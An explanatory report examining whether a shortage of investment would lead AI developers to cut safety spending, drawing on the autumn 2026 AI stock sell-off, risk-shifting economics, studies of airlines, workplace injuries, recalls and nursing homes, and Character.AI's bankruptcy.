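# Whether a fall in investment would push AI developers to cut safety, and which company structures might prevent it

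## How a shortage of investment could change what an AI developer does

An AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, and sells access to them. Training and running these models takes enormous amounts of computing power. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, spent more than they earned for years, so they paid for much of their computing with investors' money. That money also covers safety spending, meaning the staff and computing that a developer devotes to testing, safeguards and safety research, and the revenue it gives up when it delays a release to finish that work.

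A funding squeeze is when a company cannot raise the money it planned on terms it accepts. Some people worry that a squeeze would lead an AI developer to cut safety spending and turn to aggressive monetisation, meaning ways of raising revenue that put users or safety at greater risk, such as manipulative advertising, designs that keep people hooked, or rushed releases. Others expect a squeeze to slow AI development and give safety researchers and governments time to catch up. Some developers have adopted unusual company structures, such as control by a nonprofit or a trust, to keep commercial pressure from deciding how much they spend on safety and how they raise revenue. Whether these structures would work depends a good deal on how strong the pressure gets and where it comes from.

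### How developers pay for computing

Start-ups mostly raise money by selling new shares in funding rounds. S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026) counts 15 rounds at Anthropic in four years, and reports that AI companies raised more than $200 billion in 2025, half of all technology funding. Each sale shrinks the existing owners' share of the company, and few investors can provide as much as the largest developers now need, so developers also borrow. Some loans are secured on AI chips, an arrangement pioneered by "neoclouds", companies such as CoreWeave that buy the chips and rent them out. Developers also raise money through circular deals, in which a large technology company invests in a developer and the developer spends the money on the investor's cloud services. S&P Global warns that these deals inflate the technology companies' earnings and concentrate the risk in a few firms.

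A company's runway is how long its cash will last at its present rate of spending. A developer that holds $30 billion and spends $2 billion a month more than it takes in has a runway of fifteen months. Headlines about funding rounds can overstate a company's cash, because venture investors often pay in instalments and keep the right to withhold later ones. A commenter made this point under the forum post *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, but did not know whether the most sought-after start-ups have to accept such terms.

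Compute commitments are contracts that oblige a developer to pay for computing capacity in future years. In February 2026 S&P Global estimated OpenAI's infrastructure commitments at over $1 trillion across ten years, or about $100 billion a year if spread evenly, against annual revenue of $20 billion. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) puts OpenAI's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at about $50 billion at the end of November, which is still half the average yearly commitment. S&P Global also reported that the leading developers as a group had committed to sums several times larger than their own most optimistic long-term revenue forecasts, and thought it more likely than not that revenue would never fully catch up. Much of this committed spending does not appear as ordinary debt in the developers' accounts, although it uses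 up future cash in the same way.

If the company misses a payment on such a contract, the supplier can quickly cut off its computing power or sue, and a lender can seize the chips. Nobody outside the company usually has a comparable claim on its safety work, so a manager can shorten a round of testing, leave a post on the safety team vacant or bring a release forward by a month without a creditor stepping in. The saving appears in that quarter's accounts, but any loss comes later and may be hard to trace back to the decision.

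Delaying releases for safety reasons is probably the practice most likely to be cut. Researchers' salaries are likely to be small compared with the cost of computing, so dismissing a safety team saves little, whereas releasing a model a month early brings in an extra month of revenue. But some safety spending helps to sell the product, because a business that gives a model access to its own systems wants one that behaves well. That spending should survive a shortage of investment better than research on dangers that no customer has encountered yet.

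### The market fall of autumn 2026

Investors' doubts about AI led to falling prices in October 2026. Early in the month, fears about debt drove down the shares and bonds of neoclouds, *Fortune* journalist Ma (2026) reported in *AI boom hits a wall on Wall Street*. Borrowing had also become expensive for everyone. The interest rate on ten-year US government debt, a benchmark for what companies pay, rose above 5.3% that month, its highest level since 2002, the Associated Press reported in *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026).

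The day in that headline was 29 October, when the main class of shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost 12.6% after it reported weaker growth than analysts expected. EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026) gives the two figures that alarmed investors: in one quarter, Alphabet put $51.4 billion into capital spending while its operations generated $42.3 billion in cash. Weak demand for AI was not obviously the problem, since revenue at Google's cloud business had more than doubled in a year. The Associated Press noted that four out of five large American stocks rose that day, so investors were not fleeing the stock market as a whole.

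A day later S&P Global Ratings, the company's credit-rating arm, changed its outlook on Meta, the owner of Facebook, from stable to negative. Ma gives the forecasts behind the decision. Meta's capital spending would rise from $140 billion in 2026 to more than $225 billion in 2027 and $252 billion in 2028. That spending would leave Meta short of cash by $22 billion, $71 billion and $39 billion in those years, or $132 billion in total. The agency also doubted that Meta could earn money from its AI investments as readily as its rivals, which rent out their data centres, some of them to AI developers. Meta disagreed with the assessment. A negative outlook is a mild sanction, since it signals a possible downgrade within two years, as IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026) explains, and Meta kept its AA- rating, the fourth-highest grade.

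The selling continued on 20 November, when shares in Anthropic, which had only just joined the stock market, were among those that fell, according to the Associated Press' *US stocks waver as tech sell-off continues and Anthropic falls* (2026). On 4 December a report that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets set off another drop. CoreWeave lost 12%, and SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a gain of 15% in Tokyo to a loss of 7%, according to the Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). The chipmaker Nvidia fell too, though it also had problems over chips that ended up in China. Xinhua reported that shares in Oracle, the cloud and database company, reached their lowest price in more than three years.

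Between the close on 29 October and the close on 4 December, the S&P 500 index of large American companies lost 5.5% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq 7.6%. Individual AI companies did much worse, but the market as a whole did not collapse. Borrowers that lenders trusted could still raise money. In the same week as Alphabet's fall, Ma reports, Elon Musk's SpaceX closed $40 billion in debt financing, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds and Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares. OpenAI, meanwhile, cut the target of its funding round. Investors had become choosier, and the effect on a developer depended heavily on its other sources of money.

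Alphabet has income from Google's advertising, so if nobody would lend to it, it could cover its quarterly shortfall by cutting its building programme by less than a fifth, and still pay all its bills. A developer that depends on investors' money would have to make deeper cuts, earn more or persuade someone else to fund it. Anthropic was becoming less dependent on investors in 2026, as its cash flow turned positive in the first half of the year.

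The two kinds of company are less different than they seem, though. The agency expected Meta's debt to rise from about 0.1 times its earnings to more than 1.0 times by 2027, mainly because of data-centre leases, which are fixed obligations like a start-up's compute commitments. Big technology companies also invest in the independent developers as well as supplying them, so a bad quarter at one of them can leave a developer without its next funding round.

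### Four ways a squeeze could weaken caution

The simplest effect of a shortage of investment is that a developer plans over a shorter period. Suppose a safety test costs $1 million today and prevents a loss of $3 million two years from now. A company that is sure to exist in two years runs the test, but one that gives itself a 30% chance of lasting that long values the benefit at $0.9 million and skips it. This can happen even if nobody at the company is reckless or cares less about safety than before. The need to raise another funding round also encourages short-term thinking, because investors look at recent growth and a release delayed until next quarter may come too late to count. However, a developer that hopes to sell shares in the spring has a strong reason to avoid a public accident before then, though this does little to prevent slow or hidden failures.

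When contracts fix much of a developer's spending, any savings have to come from the rest. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year, of which contracts fix $7 billion, and it has to save $2 billion. That is a fifth of its total spending, but two thirds of the $3 billion it is free to change. Safety spending is part of that $3 billion, along with training runs, new products and staff. The developer can choose whether to cut safety more than the others, but the contracts force it to make much deeper cuts across this group than the fall in income alone would suggest.

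The owners of a nearly insolvent firm have an incentive to take risks, known as gambling for resurrection, because creditors or outsiders bear most of the loss. The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling explained the logic, which later writers call risk-shifting, in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). In their example, an owner borrows money and then chooses an investment. Limited liability means that the owner can lose the company but need not pay its debts from private wealth. A risky investment can therefore appeal to the owner more than a safe one with the same average return, because the owner keeps everything above the debt if it succeeds and the lenders absorb part of the loss if it fails. Jensen and Meckling added that lenders anticipate this, so they charge more for the loan or write conditions into it. People whom a badly tested AI model might harm cannot protect themselves in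 these ways, because they have no loan agreement with the developer.

Courts can make a company pay for the harm it causes, which in principle gives it a reason to take care. But liability deters little when a firm could not pay for the harm it might cause. This is the judgment-proof problem, which the legal economist Steven Shavell analysed in a 1986 article of that name. A firm with $1 million in assets can lose no more than that, whether it does $2 million of damage or $200 million. Shavell also observed that such a firm has less reason to buy liability insurance, since the policy would mostly cover losses that the firm would never have paid. A funding shortage makes the problem worse by reducing the cash a developer could use to pay damages.

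### A worked example

An invented example shows how gambling for resurrection and the judgment-proof problem combine. A developer chooses between two plans. The careful plan brings in $11 billion for certain. The hasty plan has an equal chance of bringing in $18 billion or $2 billion, and the worse outcome also does $5 billion of harm to people outside the company. On average, the hasty plan brings in $10 billion, which is $1 billion less than the careful plan, and does $2.5 billion of harm, so it is worse for the world by $3.5 billion.

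The developer also has obligations, such as compute commitments, that it must pay out of what it brings in. The owners keep what remains, and never less than zero. This is what they receive:

| Obligations | Careful plan | Hasty plan, good outcome | Hasty plan, bad outcome | Hasty plan, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 7 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| 12 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

The owners do better by being careful if the company's obligations are 2. If obligations rise to 12, care leaves the owners nothing, because 11 does not cover 12, while haste gives them an even chance of 6. For obligations D between 2 and 11, care is worth 11 − D to the owners and haste is worth (18 − D)/2. These are equal when D is 4, and above that haste is worth more.

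At that point the careful company could pay everything it owes and have 7 left over. So the temptation to rush can start well before insolvency, though how early depends on how bad a bet rushing is. If the good outcome brought in 14 instead of 18, the switch would come at 8.

With obligations of 12, the creditors would get 11 under the careful plan. Under the hasty plan they would get either 12 or 2, an average of 7. If the developer chooses the hasty plan, the owners therefore gain 3, while the creditors lose 4 and outsiders lose 2.5.

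If the firm's obligations are again 2 and a court makes it liable for the 5 of harm, haste is still worth 8 to the owners. In the bad outcome, the firm has brought in 2 and paid out 2, so it has nothing left to pay the victims, even though their claim is valid.

Suppose instead that the firm holds a reserve of 10. Care is then worth 19 to the owners (11 plus 10 minus 2), and haste without liability is worth 18. With liability, the owners lose another 5 if the outcome is bad, which happens half the time, so the value of haste falls to 15.5. This raises the margin in favour of care from 1 to 3.5, which equals the cost of haste to everyone together. Liability has this effect only because the firm has a reserve to pay from.

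A reserve also fails to deter haste when the possible harm is much larger than the reserve. If the bad outcome did 500 of damage, haste would be worth 13 to the owners, because they can lose only the reserve, while the average harm to others would be 250. Some of the harms people fear from AI are this large, and even a rich developer is judgment-proof against them, meaning it could not pay the damages.

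Among other things, the example leaves out that managers usually choose the plan, and they may care about their reputations, their staff or the public. A developer that has raised its money by selling shares and has signed few long contracts is near the top of the table, however much cash it spends. Meta and Alphabet are far from the bottom because they have advertising income. The incentive to gamble applies to a developer with large commitments, little cash and no other business. The market fall of autumn 2026 does not by itself show that any leading developer was in that position.

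### Why a squeeze might do little harm, or some good

A developer can find money without cutting safety, for example by raising prices and laying off staff. *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025), a comment published by the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, predicted that American AI companies would do both after a crash. It also predicted that they would turn from consumers towards defence and national-security contracts, including autonomous weapons and intelligence analysis. Higher prices don't put users at greater risk, but military work might, depending on what the models are used for.

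Developers may be better protected from a slump than the talk of fixed obligations suggests, because they can cut their biggest flexible cost, training and research. A commenter under *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* argued that developers can make these cuts at short notice, while the data centres that run finished models for users cost much more and need years of use to pay for themselves, so a slump would mainly hurt the cloud companies. The original poster, who had hoped for the opposite, called this a solid point because a developer could scale back training, keep selling its existing products and wait for investors to return.

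A developer short of investment can cut its spending on chips only as far as its contracts allow. A developer that rents by the month can stop renting, while one with a ten-year commitment has to pay whether it trains models or not. It can still train less without defaulting by moving chips from training new models to serving paying customers. But safety tests run on the same chips, so they then compete with paid use for chip time.

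If many developers cut back at once, the price of computing falls. The same commenter thought this might cancel out the damage to AI companies. It would certainly help some of them, but developers that signed long contracts during the boom would keep paying boom prices, so the savings would go to rivals that needed them least.

Newcomers may not gain much either. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*, Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University says he expects that old chips sold off cheaply won't threaten the technology giants, because AI chips lose their value within a few years. Optical fibre from the dot-com bust, by contrast, lasted for decades. The poster worried that researchers freed from the pressure to ship products might use cheap chips to find methods that need less computing and less data, which would speed AI up.

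Several commenters under the post expected Microsoft or Amazon to rescue OpenAI or Anthropic, or to buy what was left, and assumed that Google could manage without help. In the worked example, whether a rescue changes the owners' choice depends on when it comes. If a partner pays the creditors after the bad outcome, the owners still get nothing from care and 3 from haste. If the partner puts in 10 beforehand, the owners have a reserve of 10 against obligations of 12, and they again get 9 from care and 8 from haste.

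However, ordinary investors would not supply the 10. Even if they received every share in the company, the shares would be worth only 9, because part of their money would go to protecting creditors. A partner that already held all the shares and all the claims would gain 11. Real partners hold only some of each, but the reasoning suggests that a cloud company that is both investor and supplier is the most likely rescuer. Circular deals concentrate risk, but they may also give such a partner a reason to prefer caution. The rescuer takes control in return for its money, so the developer's safety commitments then depend on whether the new owner wants to keep them.

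The argument that a slump would give safety research more time depends on why investment fell. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, another forum post, argues that there would be no bubble if language models were a quick path to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), so a bubble means there is longer to prepare. But the same post accepts that AI could transform the economy while its developers fail to profit, because cheap rival models hold their prices down. Autumn 2026 looks more like this second case, since models kept improving fast while investors worried about spending, interest rates and revenue. A crash of this kind would reduce developers' funding without setting back the technology.

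A shortage of investment would slow the next models down, though perhaps not by much. A commenter on *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* guessed that if the bubble burst, the computing power used for 2031's models might be as little as a third of what an optimistic projection gives. In that projection, computing power grows 200 to 400 times from its late-2025 level. At that rate of growth, a threefold cut would mean a delay of about one year. The delay could be longer if, as one reader of the market-crash post described, disappointing models put off investors, developers cut costs, and the next models disappoint more.

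Safety researchers would have to make use of that year with less support. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* predicts that the public would come to see talk of AI risk as a sales pitch, that many funders would leave and that young people would go elsewhere. Frontier work would not necessarily stop. A commenter on the piece expected a company such as Google to survive in decent shape and take on researchers and half-finished data centres from companies that failed.

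*We're not prepared for an AI market crash* argues that a crash would be a political opportunity, because developers short of funds would be less able to resist restrictions, journalists would turn against them, and public anger over wasted money and harm could lead to lasting reforms. It calls for a movement outside the AI safety community to prepare for a crash, and favors acting then over waiting for an AI catastrophe to change minds. The post, written when OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing more than $5 billion a year, predicted that the bubble would burst by 2027.

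One commenter doubted most of this, arguing that failing developers would find buyers, people would go on using AI, and only investors, who are used to losing money, would be outraged. After some discussion, the commenter put the chance of a cascading crash at 25% but still preferred lobbying governments and working with the companies. A government may also protect an important industry it fears losing. Chatham House, extrapolating from existing policy, expected the US government to keep putting innovation ahead of regulation after a crash and to turn more towards military uses.

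## What companies in other industries did when money ran short

Economists have used counts of accidents or deaths at airlines, factories, mines and nursing homes to test whether companies become less safe when money is tight. Most of their studies find that they do, by a modest amount, but there are exceptions, and some of these are directly relevant to AI developers.

The main difficulty is that bad management can make a company both lose money and hurt people, in which case more money wouldn't make it safer. Accidents also cost money, so they may be the cause of a company's losses rather than the result. The better studies therefore look for companies that became richer or poorer for reasons that had little to do with how well they were run.

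### Airlines

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She counted every accident that killed or seriously injured someone or badly damaged an aircraft, and compared each airline's count with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) in the previous year. She used the previous year's margin because accidents reduce profits in the year they happen. Her model estimates an airline's accidents by multiplying its departures by an accident rate, which depends on its margin, the length of its flights, how many of them go abroad and how safe flying was in general that year.

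The airline had 7.4% fewer accidents when its margin was 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation, a measure of how much margins typically varied). At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate is imprecise, and in this basic version it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

To test whether bad management explained the link between profits and accidents, Rose compared each airline with its own average over the period. If the link came from some airlines having poor managers throughout, this comparison should have weakened it, but the link got stronger. Consistently poor management therefore can't explain the result, though a change of managers partway through could still have distorted it.

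The link was strongest at the smaller airlines, and the largest showed no clear effect, but the data were too limited to prove that the groups differed. Rose suggests that safety regulators may watch the largest airlines more closely, or that these airlines may have less trouble raising money. The study left out commuter airlines and most regional ones, so its smaller airlines were not the smallest in the industry.

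She also studied incidents, which are hazardous events short of an accident, at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. Incidents are about thirty times as common as accidents. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer incidents, but large airlines had more incidents in more profitable years. Airlines report many of these incidents themselves, and a careful airline may report more than a careless one, so the figures partly reflect how willing airlines are to report. If airlines that are short of money report less, the true effect at small airlines is larger than the measured effect.

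*How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (Phillips and Sertsios, 2013) studied lost baggage and late arrivals instead of accidents, and tried to account for the possibility that poor service had caused an airline's financial trouble. Service got worse when airlines were in financial distress, but bankruptcy affected it differently. One plausible reason is that American bankruptcy law lets a company suspend most payments to its creditors while it reorganises, whereas a distressed airline outside bankruptcy must keep making them. If so, the danger is greatest while a company is struggling to meet its obligations, and bankruptcy protection may reduce it.

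The obvious weakness of this evidence is that late baggage is much less serious than a crash. But passengers notice a missing bag within the hour and can fly with another airline next time. An airline that lets its baggage service get worse anyway may be at least as willing to cut spending on things passengers never see. On the other hand, nobody at an airline loses a licence over late baggage, as they might over a safety failure.

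### Injuries at work

Factories and warehouses have far more accidents than airlines, so effects are easier to detect there. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched US government injury records for about 25,000 workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt was higher by one standard deviation, or 22% of its assets, injuries per hour worked were 5.6% higher the next year. Injuries serious enough to make someone miss a day of work were 6.5% higher. That is more than the effect earlier research had found for a safety inspection that ends in a penalty.

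Like Rose, Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. Debt in earlier years predicted injuries but debt in later years did not, which counts against the idea that injuries drove companies into debt. However, the cash a company held or earned had no clear link with injuries once they made this comparison. That fits poorly with the theory that a shortage of money leads to more injuries, and they call this part of their evidence far from conclusive.

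Cohn and Wardlaw then studied three events outside companies' control that changed how much cash they had. In 2004 a new law let American companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. In late 2007 credit markets froze, which hurt companies whose loans happened to fall due soon afterwards. During the 2000s a rising oil price gave oil companies money they could spend on their other businesses, so Cohn and Wardlaw looked at injuries in those businesses. For each event, they paired affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones and compared how their injury rates changed.

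In all three cases, injuries fell at companies whose cash increased and rose at companies whose cash decreased. An extra standard deviation of cash flow, worth about 15% of a company's assets, would cut injuries by an estimated 8.4% to 11.9%. That estimate is an extrapolation, because the tax holiday and the credit freeze were each worth less than a third of a standard deviation and so changed injury rates by roughly 2% to 4%.

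Bad management is an unlikely explanation for these results. Companies had fixed the due dates of their loans years before the crisis, so a company with a large loan due in 2008 was mostly unlucky. The three events also affected different companies, so any rival explanation would need three separate coincidences. Each test has flaws, though. The oil test depends on only 19 companies, and injury trends already differed between the two groups of workplaces before the credit freeze.

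Companies probably cut safety because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. Wardlaw says in Canadian Occupational Safety's *Debt linked to workplace injuries* that "you often end up servicing the debt at the expense of softer claims". Such cuts may not benefit shareholders. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's market value was 6.1% lower when its injury rate had been one standard deviation higher, and they estimated that each injury cost the company nearly $99,000. They warn that poor managers could cause both the injuries and the low value. If the cost estimate is even roughly right, companies short of money are skipping safety measures that would have paid for themselves.

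Not all the research on debt agrees. An older study by Filer and Golbe, which Cohn and Wardlaw discuss, found that companies with more debt committed fewer safety violations. But its sample was small, and a company can cut spending in ways that injure people without breaking a rule that inspectors check. An AI developer could similarly run every test that its safety framework (its published rules on testing and safeguards) requires, but with fewer people and less time for each.

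Loan agreements contain covenants, which are promises such as keeping debt below a set level. A company that breaks one gives its lenders power over how it is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplace injuries and illnesses become more common after a breach, and attributes this to lenders' pressure to cut costs. Earlier research had mostly found that lenders' supervision was good for companies. Both findings can be true, because lenders can protect their money without protecting workers. Similarly, loan conditions that stop an AI developer from taking excessive risks with its creditors' money would not necessarily make it more careful about other people's safety.

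Very large debts may affect safety differently from moderate ones. Cohn and Wardlaw report that a 1997 study of airlines by Dionne and colleagues found some evidence that debt affected accidents, but only at airlines that owed more than they owned. Gambling for resurrection should be most tempting for such companies.

### Product recalls

AI developers are more likely to hurt their users or strangers than their own staff, so faulty products are a closer comparison than injuries at work. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe.

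To separate the effects of a cash shortage from those of poor management, they used two events that suddenly cut cash flow across whole industries, including at well-run companies. In a test similar to Cohn and Wardlaw's test of the credit freeze, they also found more recalls at companies that had more debt falling due when the financial crisis began. But companies choose how much to borrow, and those that borrow heavily may take more risks in everything they do.

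A more specific weakness of recall data is that a recall reflects a company's decision to admit a fault as well as the fault itself. Xie (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Disclosure Timing*, found that vehicle makers delayed large safety recalls until they had refinanced debt that was about to mature. Such a delay lowers the number of recalls before the refinancing and raises it afterwards, so it could hide or exaggerate the effect of debt, depending on when the researcher looks. The delay is also harmful in itself, because people keep driving the faulty cars. An AI developer would have the same reason to keep quiet about a dangerous flaw in its model during a funding round.

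Yang, Li and Wu (2023), in *Debt enforcement, financial leverage, and product failures*, repeated part of the work on recalls and extended it to China. More debt again went with more product failures among American manufacturers, but with fewer among Chinese ones. They argue that creditors in China have trouble enforcing their claims, so a Chinese company can invest what it borrows without much fear of default, while an indebted American company has to cut investment to keep up with its payments. China and the United States differ in so many other ways that comparing them can't settle whether this explanation is right. But it fits the evidence from bankrupt airlines, where the harm also seems to come from payments that a company cannot postpone. If so, the pressure on an AI developer to cut safety would depend a good deal on whether its cloud suppliers enforce their contracts or agree to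 wait for payment.

### Pressure when money is plentiful

Safety can also get worse in a boom. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) studied American metal mines, which sell at world prices that no single mine controls. When metal prices rose, injuries rose substantially and mines broke more safety rules, even though they had more money. Each hour of digging was worth more, so mines lost more revenue when they stopped work for safety. But when a change in prices gave mines more cash without this extra reason to hurry, injuries fell. Both haste and a shortage of money make mines more dangerous, and haste has the larger effect in an ordinary price boom.

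This is probably the most useful of these studies for thinking about AI, because it separates a shortage of money from a fall in demand, which people often confuse when they talk about a slump. If customers lost interest in AI, developers would have less money but also less reason to rush. If investors withdrew while customers kept buying, as seemed to be happening in autumn 2026, developers would have less money and just as much reason to rush. The evidence from the mines suggests that this second combination is worse.

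Profit targets can also put pressure on companies that are doing reasonably well. The Pump Handle, a public-health blog, describes a study in which Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel compared companies' injury rates with how close they came to stock analysts' profit forecasts. Companies that only just met the forecast had higher injury rates than those that beat it comfortably or missed it completely. Presumably a small saving on safety is most tempting when it decides whether the company meets the forecast.

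BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes an analysis by the researcher Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. An airline was safest when its profits were far above or far below its goal. For every 10% that profits were above or below the goal, an accident became 7% less likely.

This contradicts Rose, at least for airlines that were doing very badly. Her model assumes that accidents either rise or fall steadily as profits grow, so it couldn't have detected a peak in the middle. The two studies also cover different airlines in different decades, and Madsen measured profits against each airline's own recent performance. Whichever study is closer to the truth, a developer slightly short of the revenue it needs to close a funding round may be under more pressure to release early than one that has already missed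 its target by a wide margin.

### Who owns the company

Private equity firms buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit some years later. These buyouts are a way to test what happens when a company's debt and its owner's desire for profit increase at the same time.

Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) examined how private equity purchases affected American nursing homes in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*. Their data cover 4.2 million short-stay patients and about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017, including 1,674 that private equity firms bought. They measured deaths during the stay and the 90 days after it. They compared the same homes before and after the purchase, allowing for local trends, and found that deaths rose by only about 2%.

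But after a purchase the homes also began to admit healthier patients, which should have brought deaths down. To correct for this, the study uses the fact that people tend to pick the nearest home. Some patients go to a home owned by private equity mainly because it is close, and where they live has no visible connection with how ill they are. For these patients, going to such a home raised the chance of death by 11%. An earlier version, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients*, put the increase at 10% and calculated that this meant 20,150 lives lost over twelve years.

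Gupta and colleagues traced part of the effect to staffing. Nursing assistants spent 3% fewer hours per patient, while the homes' interest payments more than tripled. Quality fell more in homes with heavier financial obligations. But the homes took on more registered nurses, and their sickest patients seem to have been no worse off.

The gap between 2% and 11% shows how much the result depends on the correction for healthier patients. The study also cannot fully rule out that private equity firms chose homes that differed in some hidden way, although deaths in those homes had not been rising before the purchases. Earlier, smaller studies found little change in quality. One of them, which covered five chains in Ohio, used a similar method but did not look at deaths.

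Other buyouts seem to have made companies safer. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found a large and lasting fall in injuries after private equity firms bought publicly listed companies. The University of Georgia's *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces* puts the fall at 11% to 15%. The companies also committed fewer safety violations. They cut jobs mainly at their safer sites, so the improvement didn't come from closing the dangerous ones.

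An earlier draft of the study, *Private equity buyouts and workplace safety* (2018), found no such fall in injuries at companies that were already private, and linked the improvement to escaping stock market pressure for short-term results. Injuries did not fall more where more jobs were lost, which makes it less likely that workers had just become too afraid to report them. As with nursing homes, though, the buyers chose the companies, and they may have picked ones that were easy to improve.

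Two of the researchers had earlier shown that injuries rise with debt, and buyouts normally add debt. So the new owners must have done something that outweighed the effect of the debt, perhaps by planning further ahead than the stock market had allowed. They also had a financial reason to reduce injuries. Injuries cost a company money, and Cohn and colleagues found that companies with larger improvements were more likely to be sold on the stock market later.

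Nursing homes have much weaker incentives of this kind. The government provides about three quarters of their revenue, and many patients are too ill or confused to compare one home with another. A profit-seeking owner with a lot of debt can evidently make a company either safer or more dangerous, depending on whether harm costs the owner money.

### What carries over to AI

AI developers would probably also cut safety spending when money runs short, because for them too, its benefits come late and no creditor insists on it. The size of the effect may differ, because these studies mostly cover established companies with steady sales, and the changes in cash behind the estimates were often small. An AI developer that fails to raise a planned funding round could lose more than a year's income at once, and its response could be several times larger than a factory's.

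American employers have to log serious injuries, and they pay for them through lost working time, insurance and higher wages for dangerous jobs. Nobody keeps a comparable log for AI, and the worst harms that people fear would be rare and hard to trace to one developer's decision to skip a test. A developer that skipped a test would save its whole cost and bear little of any resulting harm. This suggests that AI developers would cut safety more deeply than these employers, except where the public would notice an accident and blame the developer.

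The rarity of accidents also makes the effect harder to detect. Rose needed three decades of data and nearly a thousand accidents to detect a change of about 7%. The few leading AI developers have had few serious accidents, so a change of that size would be undetectable. If they went through a slump without a disaster, that would be weak evidence that they had kept up their safety spending.

Aviation inspectors limit how far an airline can cut costs, which may be why the largest airlines stayed safe when money was short. AI regulators are newer and have no long record of accidents to learn from, so AI developers have more room to cut. That could change, because there are few enough leading developers for a regulator to watch each one closely.

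Workers who know that a job is dangerous can ask for more pay or leave, but strangers whom an AI model might harm can do neither. Ordinary users, like nursing-home patients, often can't judge the quality of what they are getting. This too suggests that AI developers would make deeper cuts, at least to safety work that doesn't help sell the product.

A year of reduced AI safety research might do less immediate damage than a year of neglected aircraft maintenance, because some AI safety work lasts. A published research method remains usable after its author loses their job, and a developer can often adapt an old safeguard to a new model, whereas aircraft need repeated maintenance. However, each new model still needs new tests.

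The studies of airlines and workplaces also measure harm per flight or per hour worked, so they don't count the harm avoided when companies cut flights or hours. Suppose a shortage of money makes each new AI model 10% more dangerous, but the developer releases 20% fewer models. The total danger falls by 12%. If the developer releases as many models as planned and saves money on testing instead, the total danger rises by 10%.

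## Character.AI: a companion chatbot company that went bankrupt

Character.AI is one of the first well-known AI companies to run out of money, and its bankruptcy made sworn figures about its finances public. Its app lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, most of which other users created. The company also faced lawsuits over the deaths of children who had used the app, so its history may help show whether a shortage of money made an AI product more dangerous.

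On 2 December 2026 the company published the result of a court-supervised auction in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A firm called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney would pay another $20 million, mainly for a permanent licence to some of the company's intellectual property. As of 5 December the court had not approved either deal, and its hearing was due on 7 and 8 December. The company hoped to complete both sales around the end of the month.

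### From a billion-dollar valuation to bankruptcy

Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas founded Character.AI in November 2021. They had developed chatbots at Google and left because they were frustrated with its reluctance to release them, according to Contrary Research, which profiles start-ups. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, reports that by March 2023 investors valued the company at more than $1 billion, although it had no revenue. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led a $150 million funding round.

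In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it a licence to the company's technology and brought back both founders, along with dozens of other employees. Little of that money seems to have stayed in the company. TBPN Digest (2025), a summary of a technology talk show, puts its cash after the deal at $100 million. AINews describes it as employee-owned after the deal, which suggests that most of Google's payment went to buying out the investors. The $100 million figure is doubtful, because the company was losing $8–9 million a month in August 2026 and called that an improvement, so it must have lost roughly $200 million or more in the two years after the deal. Either it started with more than $100 million or it got more cash later.

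The best figures come from a declaration by Colin Adams, a restructuring adviser who was chief executive when the company filed for bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays many of them from the news site 404 Media. Computing cost $13.8 million a month in 2024, $10 million a month in 2025, and about $7 million a month in the first eight months of 2026 ($56.1 million in total). The company saved money by renting cheaper chips and adapting freely available models instead of training its own. It also cut staff, and many of the remaining employees quit because they doubted it would survive.

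Revenue grew over the same period, but not enough to cover costs. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the declaration that subscriptions brought in $0.6 million in January 2024 and $2.8 million in August 2026. Advertising, which the company introduced in mid-2025, grew from $0.5 million a month to $2.5 million. Together they brought in $5.3 million in August 2026, the company's best month.

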